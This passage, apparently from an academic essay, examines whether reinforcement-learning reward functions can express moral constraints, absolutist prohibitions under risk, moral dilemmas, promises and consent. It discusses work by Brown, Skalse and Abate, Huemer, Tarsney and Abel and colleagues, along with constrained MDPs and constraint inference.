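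### The theories that Brown says resist

Brown argues that some moral theories can't be consequentialized, even on a definition meant to make it as easy as possible. On this definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right options are those that rank highest. Brown proves that this definition is equivalent to three conditions, and familiar moral theories violate each of them.

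One condition is agent neutrality, meaning that the right options can't depend on who is choosing. A constraint against killing violates this condition. If Vera and Hans each had to choose between a world in which only Vera kills and a world in which only Hans kills, the constraint would require each to choose the world in which the other kills.

Another condition is that at least one option must always be right. A theory fails this condition if it forbids every violation of a right and recognises so many rights that people sometimes can't avoid violating one.

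The remaining condition, dominance, requires that if one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the second is wrong whenever the first is available. Brown gives the example of a version of utilitarianism that breaks this rule, on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. Suppose the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units. The threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If we replace the option worth 120 with one worth 60, the threshold falls to 80, and the options worth 100 and 80 are both right. No fixed ranking can place the option worth 100 above the option worth 80 in the first choice and level with it in the second.

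Brown considers making value relative to agents or to sets of options, and objects that too many rankings would then fit the same verdicts. Hans never has to choose between an outcome as ranked for him and an outcome as ranked for Vera, so we could move all of Vera's outcomes up or down relative to his without changing any verdict. Brown concludes that under agent-relative theories each person should maximise something different, rather than everyone maximising one thing, "the good".

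The surplus of rankings resembles the ambiguity in IRL, where many reward functions fit the same behavior. Brown treats the surplus as a reason to deny that the theory is consequentialist, whereas IRL researchers generally accept the ambiguity. They also don't need a single ranking for all agents, unless they assume that people share a reward function. Another critic's paper, *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, objects more broadly that such restrictions can't fit into any theory that grounds all reasons for action in value. Neither objection rules out a reward function that merely yields the right verdicts.

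### A reward function that copies the verdicts

A reward function can forbid such an act, and we can construct it mechanically, much like the one that merely restated Ana's conduct. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider any rule that permits at least one action in each state. They assign a reward of 0 to permitted actions and −1 to all others. Their Proposition 1 implies that the optimal policies are then exactly those that choose only permitted actions.

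No reward is above 0, so no total can be above 0. Since every state has at least one permitted action, an agent can always follow the rule and get a total of exactly 0. A single forbidden action makes the total negative, and no later reward can make up for it. An agent that maximizes its total reward therefore never breaks the rule, whatever the discount factor or the consequences of its actions. If the rule prohibits killing the bystander, Vera refrains however many people the bomb would kill.

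The construction also works for most of the theories that do not fit Brown's definition. It can represent agent-relative theories because Vera and Hans can have different reward functions. It can also represent the 80 per cent rule, because a choice with an option worth 120 and a choice with an option worth 60 are different states. The option worth 80 gets −1 in the first state and 0 in the second.

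| Theory | Does it fit Brown's definition? | Can a 0 and −1 reward function copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint on one's own killings | No, it is agent-relative | Yes, with a reward function for each agent |
| The 80 per cent rule | No, it violates dominance | Yes, with a state for each set of options |
| A theory with moral dilemmas | No, some choices have no right option | No, some states have no permitted action |

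The proposition also excludes rules about patterns of action. Skalse and Abate's example is "always go in the same direction". A moral counterpart would be a rule that a judge may be strict or lenient, as long as she treats all defendants alike. If a reward function makes it optimal to always be strict and also optimal to always be lenient, then switching between the two is optimal too. A reward function can't express the rule unless the state includes how she treated earlier defendants.

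Skalse and Abate call the question of whether a reward function can express a task "rather trivial" if the task is just to make a given policy optimal. Consequentializers have a similar method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Footian Procedure, after Philippa Foot. It ranks the outcome of every act that a theory permits above the outcomes of the alternatives that the theory prohibits. Both methods are guaranteed to succeed because the rewards or rankings are chosen to match the verdicts. Their success is therefore no evidence that people who accept a constraint are maximising anything.

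### What copying costs

A reward function copied from someone's verdicts makes no predictions about new cases. Suppose we know Vera's verdicts in 100 cases and assign 0 or −1 to each action accordingly. In the 101st case, 0 and −1 fit her earlier verdicts equally well. The simpler reward function, which gives −1 for each death she causes, makes a prediction about the bomb. If she shares Nozick's view, that prediction is wrong, and we learn that we need a different account of her principle. We could fit a copied reward function to either answer by adding another entry.

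Copying can also go wrong when the environment changes. Suppose pulling a lever would drop a heavy weight on someone, so the reward for pulling it is −1. If an engineer then disconnects the lever, pulling it is harmless, but the reward is still −1. Whether an action is a killing depends on what it causes, and a table of rewards for states and actions records only which actions counted as killings in the original environment.

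Skalse and Abate prove a related result about instructions that concern what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies exactly as such an instruction does. But no single reward function matches the instruction's ranking in every environment, unless the instruction's dependence on the environment makes no difference to the ranking. To write the reward function for a particular environment, someone would have to list all the states from which the agent can return to the start. Skalse and Abate consider this contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in unfamiliar environments.

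The copied numbers also don't reflect how wrong each act is. If the rule prohibits both murder and petty lies, each gets −1. An agent who sometimes makes mistakes would then be as likely to commit a murder as to tell a lie, if the two acts had the same later effects. We could use larger penalties for worse acts without changing which policies are optimal, but we can't work out how large to make them from a list of permitted acts. Skalse and Abate have a similar reason for preferring a stricter test, which requires a reward function to rank all policies correctly. In complex environments an agent may never find the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too.

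### When every option is wrong

Copying requires at least one permitted action in each state, and some moral theories deny that there always is one. Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of David, who promised to call his wife at exactly five o'clock and, forgetting this, also promised to call a friend at the same time. He can call his wife, call his friend or call neither. If all three are wrong, David faces a prohibition dilemma. If he is required to make each call even though he can't make both, he faces an obligation dilemma.

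No assignment of rewards can make all three options suboptimal, because in any finite list of numbers at least one is the highest. If each option gets −1 and leads to equally good later states, all three tie for best and count as permissible. Rewards also can't express an obligation dilemma if a required act must score higher than every alternative, because two acts can't each score higher than the other.

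The −1s can also distort verdicts about earlier choices. Suppose that, ten steps before five o'clock, David could avoid the dilemma by lying to get out of one promise, which his principles prohibit. With γ at 0.95, lying has a reward of −1 and the dilemma has a discounted reward of −0.60, so he tells the truth. But if the lie would also let him avoid a second dilemma one step after the first, the two dilemmas would total −1.17, and he would lie. If every option in a dilemma had a reward of 0 instead of −1, he would still tell the truth, but the reward function would no longer mark any of those options as wrong.

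One response is to reject theories that contain such dilemmas. Dreier and Brown both consider them implausible, and Brown counts it in consequentialism's favour that it rules dilemmas out. Others have tried to accommodate the dilemmas by changing the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to rank three outcomes in a circle, so that each is worse than one of the others. A reward function can't do this because it gives each outcome a number, and numbers can't be ranked in a circle.

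We could instead keep the numbers but count an option as permissible only if its value is above some threshold. If all of David's options fall below it, they are all wrong. Suikkanen objects that this creates dilemmas where there are none. If David's only choice is between breaking Timothy's arm and letting five billion people die, both options may fall below the threshold, but most people think he should break the arm. Adjusting the threshold for each case would avoid this, but our only reason for each adjustment would be that it gives the verdict we wanted. Suikkanen examines five ways of consequentializing dilemmas and argues that each either puts dilemmas in the wrong places or relies on assumptions with no independent support.

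Talbot (2020), in *Why Impossible Options Are Better*, argues that the best solution is to include impossible actions in the ranking. In David's case, we could add the option of calling both people at five o'clock and give it 0, with −1 for calling one of them and −2 for calling neither. If an act is permissible only when no option, possible or impossible, scores higher, all three of David's real options are wrong. Calling neither is worse than calling one because it scores lower. Talbot thinks formal ethics needs such degrees of wrongness, along with an account of what people should do once they have failed in a duty.

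It is hard to decide which impossible actions to include in the ranking. If it included curing all disease by wishing, and that scored higher than anything David can really do, then everything he did would be wrong. We could include only impossible actions that would fulfil all his conflicting duties, but then we would have to know his duties before writing down the ranking. We also can't infer the score for calling both people at once from his behaviour. He will never do it, and if he calls his wife, an observer will see the same thing as if he thought either call was permissible.

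## Can a reward function express a prohibition that no benefit outweighs?

Absolutists hold that some kinds of act are wrong no matter how much good they do. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) cites Kant, who thought people must keep every promise, and Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought nothing could justify punishing someone known to be innocent. If Vera always knows which acts break a prohibition, a reward function can express it by giving −1 to those acts and 0 to all others. But she often has to act without knowing. Any drive could kill a pedestrian, and any jury could convict an innocent defendant. If the states included the probabilities of such outcomes, a reward function could also copy an absolutist's verdicts about risky acts, but the absolutist would first have to say what those verdicts are.

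### Penalties and thresholds

Suppose an act brings a benefit of 1 and has a chance p of breaking the prohibition, for which the reward function subtracts 1,000. The expected reward is 1 − 1,000p, so the act is permissible whenever p is below 0.001. Vera may therefore drive to work, because her chance of breaking the prohibition is lower than that. But if the benefit were more than 1,000, she should act even if she were certain to break the prohibition. If the penalty were raised to a million, the same would be true of any benefit above a million.

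Huemer thinks we should accept this result. If the certainty of breaking a prohibition gives a reason of weight W against an act, then a probability p of breaking it gives a reason of weight pW. Justice and rights can still matter so much that only extreme circumstances outweigh them. Huemer sees no clear evidence favouring absolutism over this moderate view.

Reward functions assign only finite numbers, but we could extend them to allow a penalty of minus infinity. Tarsney adopts such a representation from Colyvan, Cox and Steele in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Any chance of an infinite penalty, however small, has an expected value of minus infinity, so driving to work, which might kill someone, would score no better than murder. If every option also had some chance of fulfilling an absolute duty, worth plus infinity, the expected values would be undefined. Huemer similarly argues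 that any act might break a forgotten promise, so an absolutist about promises who tolerates no risk must condemn every act. Applying the prohibition only when a violation is certain would avoid this, but the prohibition would then almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

The remaining option is a threshold, such as forbidding any act with more than a 5 per cent chance of violation. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, objected to thresholds with a case about two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and Vera can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Her moral theory allows her to kill deliberate attackers but absolutely forbids killing anyone who endangers others by accident. Suppose she thinks each skier has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The threshold then permits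 her to shoot each skier considered separately, but it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent.

Huemer applies the same reasoning to criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of the threshold. If the chance were close to that limit in each of a million convictions, about 50 innocent people would go to prison. An absolutist who adds up the risks would have to forbid almost any system of criminal justice.

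### Replies to the skiers case

Vera could apply the threshold to the combined risk of all her acts. Shooting one skier would then use up most of the permitted risk, so she could not shoot the other. Huemer objects that the standard of proof in a trial would then depend on who was on the jury. A jury that had once convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need to be 99 per cent sure of guilt, while a new jury would need to be only 95 per cent sure.

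Another reply is to apply the threshold to each potential victim separately. Neither skier faces more than a 4 per cent risk of dying innocent, so Vera may shoot both. Huemer tests this reply by imagining a soldier, Joe, who can end a war in different ways, each of which would save many more people than it killed. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent. Joe could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a non-combatant, or he could have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million non-combatants. Each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10 per cent risk, so the rule forbids shooting the brother but permits destroying a city.

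An absolutist could also restrict the prohibition to intentional harm, arguing that people know their own intentions even when they don't know what will happen. Huemer replies that uncertainty remains, because Vera intends to shoot the skiers but doesn't know whether they are innocent.

Tarsney defends the threshold by applying it only to single choices. He does not assess the risk of a combination of acts separately, so if each shot is permissible, both are. He extends this to a marksman who could also hit both skiers with one bullet, because she still decides separately whether each skier should die. But if she can only shoot both or neither, she has a single choice, and the threshold forbids shooting because the chance of killing an innocent person is 7.8 per cent. Whether she may fire that bullet therefore depends on whether she could have shot the skiers separately. Tarsney admits that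 this is very counterintuitive, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

To show why, he starts with a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people. If one person may take that risk, a thousand people may each take it to save a different group of ten. One person may then take it a thousand times over her life, or all at once, or by pressing a single button. It should make no difference if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, or if she knows their names. But she is then killing ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids. An absolutist who permits the first risk has to reject one of these steps. Tarsney would reject the step from a thousand choices made with one button to a single choice with the same effects.

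Tarsney also gives a reason for choosing one threshold over another. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level in a ranking of outcomes and more likely to reach some level. Suppose someone half remembers promising to help Petunia paint her house during a big game. The best outcome is keeping a promise, followed by going to the game when there was no promise, then painting when there was no promise, and finally breaking a promise. If the chance that he promised is 50 per cent, painting dominates. It is as likely as the game to reach at least the second-best outcome, and it might keep a promise but can't break one. At 49 per cent painting doesn't dominate, because the game is more likely to reach at least the second-best outcome.

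This argument uses only the order of the outcomes, so it doesn't need to assign a penalty to breaking a promise. But it gives the same threshold for white lies and for punishing the innocent, and a judge who was 51 per cent sure of a defendant's guilt should not feel free to convict. Tarsney treats the threshold as a minimum that other principles might raise. Absolutists could instead ignore very small chances of violation, but Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously impairs rational decision-making.

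### Putting one value strictly first

Lee-Stronach argues in *Morality, Uncertainty* that the critics have refuted only some forms of absolutism. Another reason a fixed threshold for the chance of violation does fail is that it doesn't distinguish between the acts it forbids. If someone must choose between two equally beneficial acts, one with a 6 per cent chance of violation and the other with a 90 per cent chance, a 5 per cent threshold forbids both, even though the first is clearly better.

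A lexicographic ranking avoids this problem. It works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Vera would first compare her options by how well they respect other people, taking account of the probabilities, and would consider benefits only to break ties. She would choose the 6 per cent risk over the 90 per cent risk. She would also never be paralysed, because one of her options always ranks at least as high as the rest.

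The drawback of this priority is that benefits hardly ever matter. If driving an ambulance has a two-in-a-billion chance of wrongfully killing someone and staying at home has a one-in-a-billion chance, Vera must stay at home, however many patients are waiting. Lee-Stronach acknowledges how strict this is, but defends the priority by arguing that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong, so that helping people by torturing a child may have little or no moral value. That explains why benefits can't justify torture, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore patients over a one-in-a-billion difference in risk.

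Lee-Stronach's other proposal puts a ceiling on the value of benefits that compete with a prohibition. Suppose a violation has a value of −10, and helping n people is worth 9n/(n + 1), which approaches but never reaches 9. Helping any number of people then cannot justify an act that is certain to violate the prohibition. But a 10 per cent chance of violation has an expected value of only −1, and helping one person is worth 4.5, so Vera may take that risk. Once the chance reaches 90 per cent, no benefit is enough, so the ceiling produces a threshold that does not have to be added separately. He accepts that he must explain why helping one person should count for less when others benefit too.

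An ordinary reward function can express a prohibition that no available benefit outweighs if the total benefit is bounded. If benefits are between 0 and 1 at each step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, their discounted total can never exceed 10. A penalty of 11 then makes any action that is certain to violate the prohibition suboptimal, provided the agent can always avoid violations. In an environment with benefits of 5 at each step, the total could reach 50, and the same penalty would no longer be enough.

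### Why only weighted sums reduce to one reward

Suppose we give Vera two reward functions, one that subtracts 1 for each violation and one that counts benefits. Each policy then has two expected totals, and we need a rule for ranking policies by those totals. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can produce the same ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum, w₁ times the first reward plus w₂ times the second. The theorem holds for any finite number of rewards.

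The proof relies on a policy's expected total being linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. The total is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Suppose a single reward function reproduces the ranking. Two policies with the same total for violations and the same total for benefits must tie, so they must also have the same total under the single reward function. That total must therefore be a weighted sum of the other two, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, because no other linear function stays constant whenever both of them do. Skalse and Abate also show that the argument holds even though some combinations of frequencies don't correspond to any policy.

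They compare their result to a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi showed that if a group's preferences have a utility function, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever each member's expected utility is the same under both, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Vera's case, the sum is over her principles instead of people.

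Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to several rules that are not weighted sums, and find that a reward function can express each one only in cases where the rule is trivial.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single reward function can match it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first reward, using later rewards to break ties | All the rewards that distinguish between policies rank them identically or in exactly opposite orders |
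| Worst case | By whichever reward has the lowest total | The same reward has the lowest total under every policy |
| Number of thresholds met | By how many rewards reach their thresholds | No threshold separates some policies from others |
| Benefit subject to a threshold | By the first reward below its threshold, and by the second reward once the threshold is met | Both rewards rank policies identically, no policy meets the threshold, or every policy meets it |

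A weighted sum with a fixed penalty for violations cannot always match a lexicographic ranking that puts the prohibition above any benefit. Suppose two policies never break the prohibition, and the first brings a benefit of 1 while the second brings none. If the first policy gains a 1 in 2,000 chance of a pointless violation, the lexicographic ranking places it below the second. A weighted sum that counts a violation as −1,000 subtracts only about 0.5 for the added risk, so the first policy still ranks higher. A larger penalty would correct this comparison, but a smaller chance of violation would then cause the same problem.

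These results require the reward function to match the whole ranking of policies. Matching only the best policy is much easier. An environment with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many policies that never randomise. If any two of them with different expected numbers of violations differ by at least 0.01, and their benefits never differ by more than 50, then any weight on violations above 5,000 makes the lexicographically best policy the best under the weighted sum too. Skalse and Abate note that approximating a lexicographic ranking with weights requires knowing in advance how large the totals can be.

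The theorem is therefore a problem for absolutists who rank imperfect policies as well as the best one. For example, no reward function matches the ranking of someone who thinks that even a tiny extra risk of murder is worse than any loss of benefit. The theorem doesn't apply to an absolutist who only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, because her view includes no such ranking.

### Keeping the constraint outside the reward

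Engineers often handle prohibitions with a constrained Markov decision process. It has a reward function and a separate cost function, and the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost within a limit.

Suppose Vera chooses once between a risky act, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and a safe act, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, and her expected cost may not exceed 0.3. If she takes the risky act with probability p, her expected reward is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p and her expected cost is p. She does best by making p as large as the limit allows, which is 0.3. If the reward for the risky act rose from 2 to 2 million, she would still take it with probability 0.3, because the limit on expected cost does not depend on the reward.

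No single reward function makes this policy uniquely best. Vera should always take whichever act has the higher reward, and if the rewards are equal, every value of p is optimal. If we subtract a penalty for each unit of cost, a penalty below 1 makes her always take the risky act, a penalty above 1 makes her always take the safe one, and a penalty of exactly 1 leaves her indifferent. Skalse and Abate give the similar example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. They also cite Miura's proof that constrained processes are strictly more expressive than single reward functions for separating acceptable policies from unacceptable ones.

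A limit on expected cost still isn't quite a moral prohibition. In the skiers case, suppose the cost is the number of innocent people Vera kills, the limit is 0.05, and each shot has an expected cost of 0.04. If she wants to save as many people as possible, the best policy is to shoot one skier and then shoot the other with a probability of one quarter, which few absolutists would recommend. Setting the limit to 0 would express an absolute prohibition, but paralysis would return whenever every option carried some risk.

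The limit also applies to Vera's total cost over time. Suppose each death she causes adds 1 to that total before discounting. Letting the bomb she planted go off adds 2.99 after discounting, and killing the bystander to stop it adds 1. With a limit of 2, she must kill the bystander. A constrained process can therefore require one violation to prevent others, which a deontic constraint forbids.

### Can conduct reveal a constraint?

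In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) pointed out that a simple reward function plus a few hard constraints often describes behaviour more briefly than a reward function alone. Their algorithm starts with a known environment and reward function and adds the constraints that best explain what people do. They tested it on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

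Inferring prohibitions from behaviour relies heavily on knowing the reward function. If someone never takes a short cut, she may think it is forbidden or may simply dislike it. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Methods therefore usually assume that the rewards are observable and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. Even then, several sets may fit. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), finding the smallest set is computationally intractable, though approximate methods exist. In ethics, assuming that rewards are observable would mean assuming that we know everything a person values except her prohibitions.

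Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that inferring a constraint is often the same problem as inferring a reward. Earlier methods searched for a cost function, a weight that sets how strongly to penalise the cost, and a policy. But if the search includes every rescaled version of each cost function, the weight is redundant, because multiplying the weight by five has the same effect as multiplying the cost by five. If rewards and costs are also weighted sums of the same features, the reward minus the cost is another reward function of the same kind, and ordinary IRL can find it. In experiments on simulated control tasks, this simpler approach did as well as earlier methods or better.

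Vera may take the risky act 30 per cent of the time because she is obeying the limit of 0.3. Or she may be an entropy-maximising agent of the kind Cao and colleagues studied, with λ at 1 and an aversion to the risky act worth −1.85. The risky act is then worse for her by 0.85 overall, which also leads her to take it 30 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only this choice can't tell which explanation is right.

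An observer can distinguish a fixed limit from a fixed aversion if the rewards change and the observer knows how. If the reward for the risky act rises from 2 to 4, the limit still holds Vera to 30 per cent, but an aversion of −1.85 no longer outweighs the benefit, and she takes the risky act 76 per cent of the time. Distinguishing an absolute prohibition from a very strong aversion is harder. If an optimal agent refuses every bribe up to a million pounds, her aversion to taking bribes must be worth at least a million pounds, but no list of refusals can show that it is infinite.

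The two explanations also lead to different predictions in new environments. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares inferring an explicit constraint with correcting the reward function to discourage the same behaviour. Correcting the reward needed less data, but the corrected reward could fail to keep an agent safe in a new environment. Transferring an explicit constraint reduced this problem.

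Inferred constraints have transfer problems too. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that the usual inference methods approximate a set containing both the failure states and the states from which failure has become unavoidable. Careful drivers, for example, avoid both falling off a cliff and approaching it too fast to stop. An observer would infer a prohibition on both, but with better brakes some of the forbidden speeds would be harmless. The paper suggests observing people under varied conditions and keeping only what all the inferred constraints forbid. The moral counterpart would be separating a principle from the precautions a person takes to follow it.

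### A constraint written in logic

Some designers state the prohibition themselves instead of inferring it. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) give an agent a reward function for its task and a separate formula, in a logic of obligation, for the norms it must respect. In their example, the reward function encourages a home care robot to finish its tasks quickly, while the norms cover things such as privacy and the order of showering, breakfast and medication. They argue that designing a single reward function to balance speed against these norms is full of pitfalls.

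Their algorithm repeatedly improves the policy while ensuring that it still satisfies the formula. It is certain to reach a policy that no small permitted change would improve, but a very different policy might do better. The formula also still depends partly on rewards. In the logic they use, an agent ought to bring about whatever would result from acting optimally, so each obligation implies a second, unstated reward function under which complying is optimal.

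The formulas can include probabilities, such as a requirement of at least a 0.5 probability of reaching a goal while avoiding a pit. Makarova and Abbas say that engineers often derive such numbers from the failure rates of a system's components. That is a better basis for a threshold than most absolutists have, but the designer still has to choose the period it covers. Suppose the robot has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance each day of injuring someone. Its chance of avoiding injury is 99.9 per cent over ten days but only about 69 per cent over ten years. A 99 per cent requirement would therefore permit the robot's behaviour if it covered ten days but forbid it if it covered ten years.

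## Can a reward function express promises and rights?

Ana has a duty to help on Saturday because she promised to earlier in the week. In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross listed keeping promises alongside making amends for past wrongs and returning past favours as duties, and all three rest on earlier acts. Ana's state "promise outstanding" recorded the earlier act, so a Markov reward function could take account of it. That becomes difficult when the state description leaves out the relevant part of the past.

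### Taking turns

Arnold and colleagues constructed a three-state environment with this problem. They label its events with letters, but taking turns washing up has the same structure. Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat, and the three states are "Ben has just washed up", "dinner is over" and "Ana has just washed up". Once dinner is over, Ana can either wash up or leave it to Ben, and then the next dinner comes round. One norm requires her to wash up if Ben did it last time, and the other requires her to leave it to him if she did.

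Ana must alternate to follow both norms. But she is in the same state, "dinner is over", every evening, and every Markov reward function has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Such a policy breaks the norms half the time, and so does any policy that chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Arnold and colleagues therefore conclude that no reward function captures the norms.

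That figure compares each choice with what someone who had always taken turns would do that evening. If Ana's own earlier choices determine whose turn it is, she can follow the norms at most half the time. Suppose she washes up with probability q each evening. She follows the norms if she washes up the evening after Ben did, which has probability (1 − q)q, or leaves the dishes the evening after she did them, which has probability q(1 − q). The total, 2q(1 − q), is at most a half. If she always washes up, she breaks the norms every evening after the first.

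A reward function could make washing up and not washing up equally good. Alternating would then be optimal, but so would never washing up. Ana washes up on half the evenings, so an observer who used Cao and colleagues' model would infer that the two actions are worth the same to her overall. The observer would infer the same about someone who tossed a coin every evening to decide.

Splitting "dinner is over" into two states, according to who washed up last, fixes this. A reward of 0 for taking turns and −1 otherwise then makes alternating the only optimal policy. But each yes-or-no fact about the past doubles the number of states. If Ana might have made any of ten promises, every state needs 1,024 versions. Arnold and colleagues note that to cover every conceivable norm, a state would have to contain the agent's whole history. The agent would then never be in the same state twice, and an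 observer could not use its behavior in one state to predict its behavior in another, which was the main reason for inferring a reward function. One could merge morally similar states or record only morally relevant facts, but Arnold and colleagues argue that something other than IRL would have to determine which states are similar and which facts are relevant.

### Remembering consent

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tests the problem on a simulated care robot. A patient sometimes signals that he wants care or that he no longer wants it, and each signal has a 10 per cent chance of occurring at each step. The robot should give care if and only if the latest signal was consent. The state includes any signal from the current step and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, but it has no separate entry for the latest signal. An inverse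 reinforcement learning algorithm observed 30 runs of correct behaviour, each 30 steps long, and inferred a reward function. In each of 500 trials, a robot following that function did the wrong thing on between 30 and 70 per cent of steps.

Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to missing memory, but the state they describe contains enough memory to follow the norm. A robot that obeys any signal it receives and otherwise repeats its previous action will always do the right thing after the first signal, and a reward of 0 for these actions and −1 for all others makes this policy optimal. The failure more likely occurred because the algorithm attached rewards to states alone. The robot's choice affects only whether the next state records care, and does so in the same way in every state. Rewards for states alone therefore favour the same action everywhere, and always giving care is wrong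 about half the time.

Repeating the previous action is still a poor substitute for remembering consent. If the robot mistakenly gave care after the patient refused it, the reward function would favour giving more care until the next signal, which arrives after five steps on average. The reward function can count those later acts as wrong too only if the state records the refusal.

Kasenberg and colleagues expect defenders of IRL to say that designers can add such facts to the state. They reply that designers would have to know what to add before the system had learned the norm, and that knowing which parts of the past matter to a norm is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". They prefer to search directly for a norm written in temporal logic, so that each candidate norm determines what the system must remember to check it. They concede that this method still needs a list of facts that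 might matter, such as whether the patient has consented, though IRL usually needs a similar list of features.

Engineers also use "reward machines", which have a few memory settings that change when certain events occur, and the reward depends on the current setting. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again. Two settings would be enough for Ana's washing-up. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) explains that the environment has to label the relevant events for the machine. For promises, someone would have to decide beforehand whether a nod, or a promise made under threat, counts as a promise.

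Michael Bowling and colleagues proved in 2023 that a Markov reward function can represent a person's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference (summarised in Abel and Ho, *The syntax and semantics of goals*, 2026). Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that if we put the same event before two possible futures, the gap in value between them may shrink but their ranking may not reverse. Promises can reverse the ranking. Ana would rather spend Saturday at the concert than carrying boxes, but if both futures begin with her promising to help, she ranks carrying boxes higher. The axiom holds again if we describe the concert after the promise as one she attends by breaking a promise, which amounts to adding the promise to the state.

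### Acts that are permissible only in combination

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues ask more generally which tasks a reward function can express. They imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who will maximise whatever reward function she gives him. They consider three kinds of task, each with a rough moral counterpart.

| Task | Moral counterpart |
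|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | A division of whole ways of acting into permissible and impermissible |
| A partial ordering of policies | A ranking of ways of acting, which may leave some pairs unranked |
| A partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions | A ranking of courses of events, which may also be incomplete |

To express a set of acceptable policies, a reward function must give every acceptable policy the highest possible total from the starting state, and every other policy a lower total. For the orderings, its totals must follow the specified order. Abel and colleagues proved that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward function can express in certain environments.

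One of their examples has two states with the same two actions in each, and the task is to take a different action in each state. Suppose Nadia chairs a debate every morning and afternoon and decides whether the Reds or the Blues speak first. Either party may go first in the morning, as long as the other goes first in the afternoon. Her acceptable policies are Red–Blue and Blue–Red, and her unacceptable ones are Red–Red and Blue–Blue.

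A reward function assigns four numbers, one for each party going first in the morning and one for each party going first in the afternoon. The combined total for the two acceptable policies includes each number once, and so does the combined total for the two unacceptable policies. Because these totals are equal, the reward function cannot score both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. Discounting does not change this, because it affects the morning numbers equally in both totals, and likewise the afternoon numbers.

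Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker test, which lets acceptable policies have different totals as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable policy. This helps with imperfect duties, which leave people some choice about when to fulfil them. Suppose Ana must give to charity in June or December, and may give in both. If all three acceptable policies tie for best, then never giving ties with them, by the same arithmetic. A reward of 1 for each gift passes the weaker test, because the totals before discounting are 2 for giving twice, 1 for giving in either month alone, and 0 for never giving. But an agent who maximises this reward will always give twice, although the duty requires only one gift.

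Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They varied six features, such as the number of states, the discount factor and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a reward function could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. More sets were expressible on the weaker test, and fewer were expressible as the acceptable policies became more varied.

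We can infer little from these proportions about how many moral principles are inexpressible, since people don't choose their principles at random from a list of 81 policies. But the proportions do show that the problem isn't confined to a few specially constructed cases. The experiment relied on an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists, but the algorithm needs the full set of acceptable policies. Someone who watched Nadia always put the Reds first in the morning and the Blues first in the afternoon could easily find a reward function that fits, and would never learn that she considered the reverse order just as good.

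Adding a record of who spoke first that morning solves Nadia's problem, as it did Ana's. Another solution is to keep the states unchanged and use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) defines a policy as acceptable if its total for each reward reaches a threshold. One reward could count how often the Reds go first, and another could be its negative, so that the two thresholds set a lower and an upper limit on the count. With γ at 0.9 for each session, the discounted count is 5.3 if the Reds go first every morning and 4.7 if they go first every afternoon. It is 10 if they always go first and 0 if they never do. Limits of 2 and 8 therefore separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. Miura proved that thresholds can do this for any set of policies that never randomise, provided no acceptable policy takes the same actions equally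 often in the same states as an unacceptable one.

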